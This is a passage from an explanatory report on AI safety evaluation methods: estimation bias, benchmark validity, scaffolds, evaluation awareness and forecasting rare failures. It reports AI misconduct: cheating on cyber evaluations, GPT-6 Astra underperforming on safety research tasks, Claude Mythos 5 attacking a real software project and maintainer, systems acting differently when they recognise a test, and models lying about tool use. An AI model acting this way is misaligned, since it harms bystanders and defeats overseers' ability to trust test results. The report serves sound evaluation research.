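Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that bias can make machine-learning methods' automatic estimates of both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty wrong. These estimates can therefore mislead an evaluator who uses them to decide whether more work would help.

One popular method, the deep ensemble, trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. Each network predicts an average outcome and the amount of noise around it. Researchers treat disagreement between the predicted averages as epistemic uncertainty, and the average predicted noise as aleatory uncertainty. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree with one another, so the epistemic estimate is low. They also count their own errors as noise in the data:

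estimated noise variance ≈ true noise variance + bias²

For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the networks' predictions are off by 0.3, their estimate of the noise will be about 0.32.

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true curve and the true noise. In one region, the curve bent sharply and the data had almost no noise. The ensemble failed to follow the bends, and it estimated substantial noise and little epistemic uncertainty. With 500 training examples instead of 50, it was more confident and still overestimated the noise. Across eight methods, the researchers found no correlation between the epistemic estimate and the actual bias.

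More data did reduce the ensemble's average bias, by about a third between 100 and 500 examples, because neural networks can in principle learn the true curve, which a straight line cannot do. The bias came from limited data and from training procedures that favour simple curves. An evaluator who takes the two estimates at face value could stop just when a better model would help most, because low epistemic uncertainty suggests that little is left to learn and high noise suggests that the remaining errors are chance.

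Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, replies that the estimates can still be trusted under a condition called epistemic calibration. A method meets the condition if, among all cases given the same distribution of predicted probabilities, the outcome occurs as often as the distribution's average predicts. Hoarau proves that the spread of the distribution then carries no further information about the outcome, so it can't contain a hidden signal of bias. The paper also proposes a measure of how far a method falls short of the condition. Hoarau regards the two results as complementary. Checking the condition requires known outcomes, so an evaluator who has them only for test tasks can't use this check to rule out bias in deployment.

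### Signs of specification error

More data of the same kind can at least help expose a wrong model. With 11 observations in each range, the simple machine's estimates for low and high efforts are 0.549 and 0.533, a difference well within sampling error. With 91 observations in each range, they are 0.611 and 0.528, a gap nearly four times its standard error. Pooling all the data hides this gap because it produces a single, precise estimate.

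An agent's failure rate will differ between easy and hard tasks, so a difference between subsets is a warning only if the assessment model assumes the quantity is the same in all of them. Suppose the company corrects for missed failures by assuming that its grader misses 20% of them everywhere. If an audit finds that the grader misses 5% in short conversations and 40% in long ones, the correction will be wrong whenever real conversations are longer than the test ones.

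Failed predictions under new conditions are another sign of a wrong model. In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. An analyst fits a slightly wrong model to 91 early readings and predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The real peak is 12.2, and it comes in less than half the predicted time. Holding back a random tenth of the readings wouldn't have exposed the error, because those readings would have come from the same early period. The company should therefore hold back a whole type of request rather than a random sample, write down the failure rate it expects on those requests, and then run them.

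Disagreement between methods that should agree is also evidence that something is wrong. Anyone who had measured gravity another way would have rejected the value of 6 that best fitted Plumlee's ball. In Chen's audit of the τ-bench evaluation, the recorded and corrected success rates differed by far more than sampling error could explain. Agreement is weaker evidence, because methods that share an assumption can all be wrong in the same way, like the networks in an ensemble. A grader that misses a fifth of failures on every kind of task would also pass the first two checks if the company used it throughout. An independent measure, such as a person re-marking the transcripts, would be needed to reveal the problem.

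To estimate how large the specification error might be, the company could use a method from *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025). The paper separates internal discrepancy, which modellers can assess by experimenting on the model, from external discrepancy, which such experiments cannot measure. To assess internal discrepancy, modellers run the model many times with different plausible simplifying assumptions and measure how much the results change. The company could do this with its existing transcripts by recalculating the failure rate with other defensible graders, task weights and rules for borderline cases.

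If five versions gave failure rates of 4%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 6%, their standard deviation would be one percentage point, which is as large as the sampling error after 475 tests. This figure excludes external discrepancy, such as a change in what customers ask for. Goldstein and colleagues advise modellers who find a large internal discrepancy to identify the assumptions that cause most of it and consider changing the model. If the choice of grader caused most of the spread, the company should work on the grader before running another thousand tests.

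## How test conditions change the measured safety of AI systems

The refund company can measure how much a test condition matters by changing only that condition and seeing how far the result moves. When researchers did this with published AI safety tests, the format of the questions alone moved some scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. For comparison, a test of 1,000 independent tasks has a 95% margin of error of at most about 3 points. A shift like this becomes specification error if the tests use one condition, deployment uses another, and the assessment model treats the two as the same.

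Three kinds of mismatch matter most. The tests may measure a different property from the one in the claim, they may run the AI system in a different setup from the one customers use, or the system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Tests that measure the wrong property

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the property it is supposed to measure. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial control equipment. The system got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A high score can also mislead, because a system that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not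 have. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether a developer choosing between AI systems could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 language models released in 2024 and 2025, using the official software and scoring rules. In R-Judge, the language model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The researchers also ran a jailbreak test as a check from outside the four benchmarks, using prompts written to get around a system's safety training.

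The table shows how similarly pairs of tests ranked the systems. A rank correlation is 1 if both tests put the systems in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The R-Judge score here is the share of safe records that a system labels safe.

| Pair of tests | Do they target the same behaviour? | Systems compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
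| R-Judge and InjecAgent | No | 21 | +0.30 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | No | 18 | +0.02 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | No | 19 | −0.33 |
| AgentHarm and the jailbreak test | Largely | 19 | +0.72, adjusted for general knowledge |
| InjecAgent and AgentDojo | Yes | 5 | Too few systems to tell |

Wang and colleagues expected the low correlations in the first three rows, because resisting hidden instructions is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. The low correlations therefore don't show that any of the benchmarks is bad, but it is a mistake for a developer to report one of these scores as the safety of an agent. Agreement between tests of the same behaviour would be better evidence of construct validity. Of the four benchmarks, only AgentHarm and the jailbreak test should agree with each other. They do, but the data cover only five systems, and the 95% interval for the correlation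 runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

Choosing a different benchmark can reverse a decision about which system to use. Among the 18 systems that completed all three of the larger benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, the worst on R-Judge and the second worst on InjecAgent. Some of its high AgentHarm score may reflect incompetence, because it is a small language model and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A developer who relied on that score when building a more capable agent could find the agent less safe than expected.

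Wang and colleagues found that having too few tasks was unlikely to be another reason why the rankings disagree. They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks into two random halves and compared the scores from each half. After they adjusted for the full length of the test, the correlation was at least 0.96 for every measure in the table that they could check this way. With this much noise, AgentHarm and R-Judge would correlate at about 0.97 if they measured exactly the same property. They actually correlated at 0.02, and adding more tasks of the same kind would barely change that.

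The small number of AI systems was a more serious limitation. An early comparison of seven systems found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The correlation disappeared with 18 systems, and about a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with 18, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's systems were left out. The audit therefore shows clearly that these 18 systems rank differently on different tests, but it gives only a rough idea of how strongly the tests are related in general.

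### Scoring rules

A benchmark can have sensible tasks and still measure the wrong thing because of its scoring rule. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a system catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues ranked, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

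InjecAgent shows that a scoring choice few readers would notice can greatly change a model's measured safety. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable answer on only 116 of the 300 tasks, and it resisted the hidden instructions on 32% of those, with a sampling margin of about 8 points. The score rises to 74% if the evaluator counts every unusable answer as safe, and falls to 12% if the evaluator counts them all as successful attacks. The right choice depends on what the surrounding software does with an unusable answer in deployment. If it discards the answer and stops, the higher figure may be closer to the truth. An engineer could check the software's behavior in an hour, while running thousands more tasks would not close the 61-point gap.

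Few papers that introduce benchmarks quantify even the sampling error. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, though this could be just an argument that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. About 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% chose at least some of their tasks because the data were easy to obtain.

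Convenient data can hide a language model's weaknesses. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model could answer them all and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

### Scaffolds and question formats

Most safety benchmarks send a prompt straight to a language model and score the reply. In deployment, the same model usually works inside a scaffold, software that divides up tasks, calls tools and passes messages between steps. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a system refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

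The language models gave a safe response 75.9% of the time when called directly. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and another had a second copy criticise the first answer. Each lowered the safe rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate worker and combines the answers. It lowered the safe rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

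Much of that drop may come from the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when map-reduce split them up, the workers nearly always lost the answer options. Gringras therefore asked five language models 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the open-ended versions, the models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on social bias, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Software picked out the multiple-choice answers and an AI grader marked the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading and don't show that removing the options makes a language model safer.

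These shifts are on the same scale as sampling error, so the two can be compared. If tests used one condition and deployment used the other, the shift would be a bias. The last column of the table therefore uses the shift as the bias in the earlier formula, p(1 − p)/bias², where p is the safe rate under the original condition.

| Change in condition | Shift in measured safety | Tests after which the standard error is as small as the shift |
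|---|---|---|
| Adding a tool loop or a critic | −0.8 points | About 2,900 |
| Adding map-reduce | −7.3 points | 34 |
| Open-ended questions about social bias | +4.8 points | 23 |
| Open-ended questions about misconceptions | +5.7 points | 51 |
| Open-ended questions about sycophancy | +19.6 points | 6 |

An evaluator who plans to add a critic to the agent can reasonably test without one until the sample reaches the low thousands, but should change the test setup after a few dozen tasks at most if the agent will use map-reduce.

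But the effects differed widely between language models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change was only 0.4 points and not statistically significant. A developer can't apply a standard correction for map-reduce to a new system, because even the direction may be wrong. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

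The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. These are shares of the variation among individual responses, which is large because each response is either safe or unsafe, so even a small share can reflect a sizable difference between scaffolds. For a safe rate near 75%, 0.5% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation between setups of about 3 percentage points, many times the standard error of an average over 15,000 responses. Part of the benchmarks' larger share reflects real differences rather than error, since the benchmarks define safety differently and some are much harder than others.

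Gringras also checked whether other reasonable ways of analysing the data would have changed the findings. One set of 18 analyses varied which benchmarks and language models to include and how to treat answers that the software couldn't read. Map-reduce had a significant effect in all 18. Results for the critic scaffold were less stable. It slightly lowered safety in the main analysis, but significantly improved it in 74.2% of a wider, exploratory set of 384 analyses. The data therefore support the claim that map-reduce lowers average safety on these benchmarks, but they don't show whether a critic helps.

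The scoring method also affected the results. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for keywords instead of using an AI grader, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. In a separate trial of commercial scaffolds, a bug in the answer-extraction code produced a false gap of 48 points. Gringras found the bug by reading responses next to their scores. Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software and was also one of the systems tested. Excluding it reduced the effect of map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

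### A setup error in a cyber evaluation

A test may also differ from use by accident. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI systems had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the AI systems reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

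The mistake does little to weaken the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over such a network once an attacker has a foothold inside, although the model still started without any login details. It removes most of the support for the claim that the model can break in from outside, because the test skipped that step. AISI did not report runs without the error, so how many percentage points it added is unknown.

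Several other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the AI systems' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and one of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Other conditions made the test harder. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. AISI also thought that the systems' abilities probably exceeded what it had reported, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In its earlier test of Mythos Preview, AISI had found that performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Because these conditions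 bias the results in both directions, it is unclear whether the test overstates or understates what the systems could do in a real attack.

Sampling error is much easier to calculate. Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, at 95% confidence. Another 47 runs, all successful, would raise that bound to 95% and cost about $7,900 at the median of $168 a run. AISI had already spent five months building the range, so the extra runs would be a small added expense for anyone who needed to know whether the success rate from that starting point was 80% or 95%, but few decisions would depend on that difference. Mathur reports that in the next version AISI will instead strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the two would show how much the extra access helps.

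### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. It causes specification error only if the system then behaves differently. Suppose a system believes it is in a test on a share a of test tasks and a share b of real ones. Let its failure rate be f_test when it believes this and f_real when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

failure rate in deployment − failure rate in tests = (a − b) × (f_real − f_test)

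The first factor is about recognition and the second about behaviour. Williams and colleagues' transcript-sorting results suggest that the first can be more than 93 percentage points, which is close to its maximum. If the refund agent could tell tests from real use that well, and failed on 2% of the tasks it thought were real but 1% of those it thought were tests, the test would understate its failure rate by nearly one percentage point.

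AI systems can also learn a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This single demonstration shows that recognition is possible, but it doesn't give a rate for a or b.

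The second factor is harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe what a system would have done if it had believed something else. After testing whether recent Claude systems would sabotage safety research, AISI said it couldn't rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. OpenAI likewise lists evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra can show, but evaluators can't use either warning to correct a score.

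A better approach is to keep the task the same and change only the cue. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, giving it matched programming tasks described as either safety research or capabilities work. The system met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the other, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. The experiment varied the stated purpose of the task, not whether it was presented as a test, so it doesn't estimate f_real − f_test. But it shows that changing a task's description can greatly affect performance, and that matched tasks can reveal the effect. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the system was underperforming strategically, and suggested that it may have treated the safety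 tasks as suspect while avoiding an open refusal.

### Replaying an incident under altered conditions

In July 2025, AISI criticised tests for scheming (an AI system secretly doing things its developers don't want) because many had no hypothesis or control condition. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the criticism and the researchers' defence that an extreme scenario can show what a system is capable of under specific circumstances. That is a fair aim, but such a demonstration doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or which feature of the scenario caused it.

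In July 2026, AISI was testing cyber capabilities under what its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access allowed and some safety filters turned off. During the testing, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against a real software project and its maintainer, both unconnected to the test. No harm resulted, but the incident gave AISI a reason to run a controlled experiment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why the incident happened.

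Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, so it may have acted as it did only because it thought no real people were involved. An evaluator who accepted this explanation would expect Mythos 5 to behave much better in ordinary use, where the people are plainly real. That expectation is an assumption in the assessment model, and AISI could test it.

Researchers at the UK's AI safety institute put Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of the original evaluation, starting from a standard summary of what it had done so far. They let it continue in some runs and asked it in others whether going ahead would be harmful. They also edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. If a mistaken belief about the target had caused the misconduct, this edit should have made it less common, but The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute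 finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate didn't fall.

Mythos 5 may have believed the edited summary and carried on regardless, or it may have gone on believing that the target was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the experiment, presents evidence relevant to both explanations. The system frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The Indian Express adds that the mistakes in the system's justifications never led it to treat a simulated target as real, a pattern one might expect from a system reasoning towards a conclusion that let it finish the task.

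The experiment can't fully distinguish between the two readings, because the targets in the replays were simulated and a direct question may draw the system's attention to harm it would otherwise have ignored. Still, if the reassuring assumption were correct, telling Mythos 5 the truth about its target should have restrained it, and it didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the system's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in other AI systems, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

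An experiment that starts near the decisive moment also needs far fewer runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other AI systems. When a behaviour is this common, about 20 runs under each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves it. If the behaviour occurred in only 1% of runs started from the beginning, the same chance of detecting a halving would require about 4,700 runs under each condition.

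The 83% applies only after the system has reached that point in the transcript, so it isn't a failure rate for ordinary use and can't be compared with the 7.3 points for map-reduce. The replays don't show how often real tasks lead to a similar situation. If one in 1,000 did, and the system then behaved as it did in the replays, the resulting misconduct would occur on about 0.08% of tasks.

Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that the AI system can't solve within the rules. The refund company could build an equivalent by writing requests that its agent can't satisfy without breaking company policy. It could then run each request twice, once with customer details that make the test obvious and once with details copied from a realistic account.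 If the agent broke policy more often with the realistic details, the difference would be an estimate of how far the company's ordinary tests understate this kind of failure.

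## Forecasting failure rates in deployment from tests

Experiments that change one test condition at a time can show the refund company that its tests are misleading, but the company still needs to estimate how often its system will fail for customers. Researchers at Anthropic estimate failure rates by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries to rarer ones that the tests didn't include. OpenAI replays real conversations using an AI system it hasn't released yet, then checks the forecast after release.

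### Counting near misses

Suppose the refund agent passes two test requests, but would fail the first once in 50 runs and the second once in a billion. A test that records only passes and failures gives the same result for both. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour of interest. An evaluator can estimate this probability by running the query many times. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, the evaluator can instead calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives each word.

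With elicitation probabilities for a set of test queries, an evaluator can forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour if each runs once.

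Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If each of a million requests had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, no single request would look dangerous, but the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

### Extending a line into the tail

The forecast starts from m test queries and works as follows.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.
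2. Take the ten highest scores. The i-th highest of m scores marks roughly the level that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed.
3. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten points. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

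Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests. The tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the riskiest has 0.1%. For simplicity, the table is based on the line through those two points alone, with one request in 100 taken to have a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 a probability above 0.1%.

| Level that one request in ... exceeds | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
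|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Extrapolation |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% | Extrapolation |

The company would have to test about a million requests to find one as risky as the request in the last row, so assuming a straight line replaces about 999,000 tests. The assumption also makes the forecast sensitive to a few results. The forecast for the one-in-a-million request would be 1.4% if the riskiest test request had a probability of 0.05%, and 15% if it had a probability of 0.2%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it among the method's limitations.

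The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many random values approaches one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel, log S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel because picking the worst of n queries resembles optimisation, and a language model's prediction error is known to fall along a similar line as training continues. This reasoning is an analogy, and the line may bend at high scores for a particular AI system.

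### How close the forecasts came

The main experiment concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues had an AI system write 100,000 queries designed to draw out the information. They then calculated the probability that each of four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both) would reply with one specified sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared these forecasts with the highest probability among the held-out queries.

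The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The comparison method was a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table shows average absolute errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
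|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude seems high given that 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who uses one forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

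More testing improved the line's forecasts much more than the log-normal fit's. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the line's average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal error only fell from 2.1 to 2.0. Most of the log-normal error is specification error, because a curve fitted to ordinary queries has the wrong shape for extreme ones. For behaviour frequency, the log-normal error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 with more test queries, though larger test sets also left only rarer behaviours to forecast.

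The method also worked on a less hostile set of queries. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of this probability for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

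For an agent like the refund company's, the number of runs needed may be the larger obstacle. A failure can unfold over many steps in many ways, so the company couldn't calculate its probability from that of a single sentence and would have to run each request repeatedly. Seeing about ten failures on a request with an elicitation probability of 0.01% takes about 100,000 runs. The ten requests used to fit the line in the example would take about half a million in total, not counting the runs needed to identify them. This method requires repeated runs, though they add little to an estimate of the average failure rate. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping queries once they look unlikely to be among the riskiest. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they took 100 to 500 outputs from each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the reply. Among cases where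 the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above it in deployment, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

### A kind of query that the tests never met

Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that real adversaries adapt to the system and that users find new uses for more capable systems. The forecast can also fail when the assumption holds. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 involves a gift card bought with another gift card, and the agent mishandles most of these. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million real requests will contain about 100. If the sample contains none, the line through its ten riskiest requests describes only the tail of ordinary requests.

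*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast's error into parts. The first is noise from which queries happened to land in the test set. With ten scores, this noise pushes the forecast upwards on average, which fits the finding that only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The second comes from curvature. If risk scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. The third arises when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test set missed, and it always makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's main experiments deliberately create this situation, for example with attack prompts that make up 0.32% of queries, so that a test set of 44 usually contains none and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one.

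They also tried the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. The behaviour they forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of another 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose that case to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts produced worse underestimates. Jones and colleagues generated their queries for each substance with one AI system and one set of instructions, so those queries were probably more alike than messages from real users.

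The same problem weakens the evidence from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which reports reliable forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen queries. The data were 309 harmful requests, each worded 25 ways, and a random 30% of all the wordings served as the test set. Almost every request would therefore have had at least one wording in the test set, so deployment contained new wordings but hardly any new kinds of request.

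Running more tests from the same source helps only once the sample is large enough to include the rare kind of query. A company that can name that kind in advance can do better by sampling it deliberately, forecasting its failures separately and weighting the result by how often customers send it. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the AI system so that the riskiest queries fall close to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings and also lowered the worst-case risk. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of safety, since an AI system might learn to misbehave later in its reply, in the part the score doesn't cover. They checked for this in one experiment and found no leaks of the secret the system was supposed to protect.

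Evaluators can also search for rare failures while keeping track of how rare they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second and a tenth of those pass the third, the probability that a random prompt reaches the third is one in 1,000. This can take as few as 200 evaluations and doesn't assume a straight tail. But the random prompts come from a mathematical construction and needn't resemble anything a customer would type, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are not estimates of prevalence in deployment. The technique is better suited to comparing two AI systems on a common standard.

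### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from the queries that users have actually sent. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. Sample conversations at random from the recent use of a released AI system. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Have the unreleased system write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
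3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, and use the rate among the new replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new system and compare the rates.

They tested this on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its systems, and the team removed identifying details. The sample excludes business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's API, and any conversation with an attached file.

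The team tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. In one, which the team calls calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the simulated and the real replies.

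### Forecasts against observed rates

The transfer factor is the failure rate in deployment divided by the failure rate in tests. It is 1 if the test rate is exactly right and above 1 if the tests make the AI system look safer than it is. The table gives the factor for seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Transfer factor |
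|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

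Across all 20 categories, the median transfer factor was about 1.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across releases was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the larger errors were all underestimates, which made the model look safer than it was. Nine of the twelve forecasts that were too low missed by more than a factor of about 1.5, but none of the seven that were too high did.

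Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, publishing them and the scoring rules before looking at the outcomes. The first was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates would. The second was that it would do better than a forecast from OpenAI's existing safety tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier systems misbehave. They scored each forecast by how likely it had made the observed counts.

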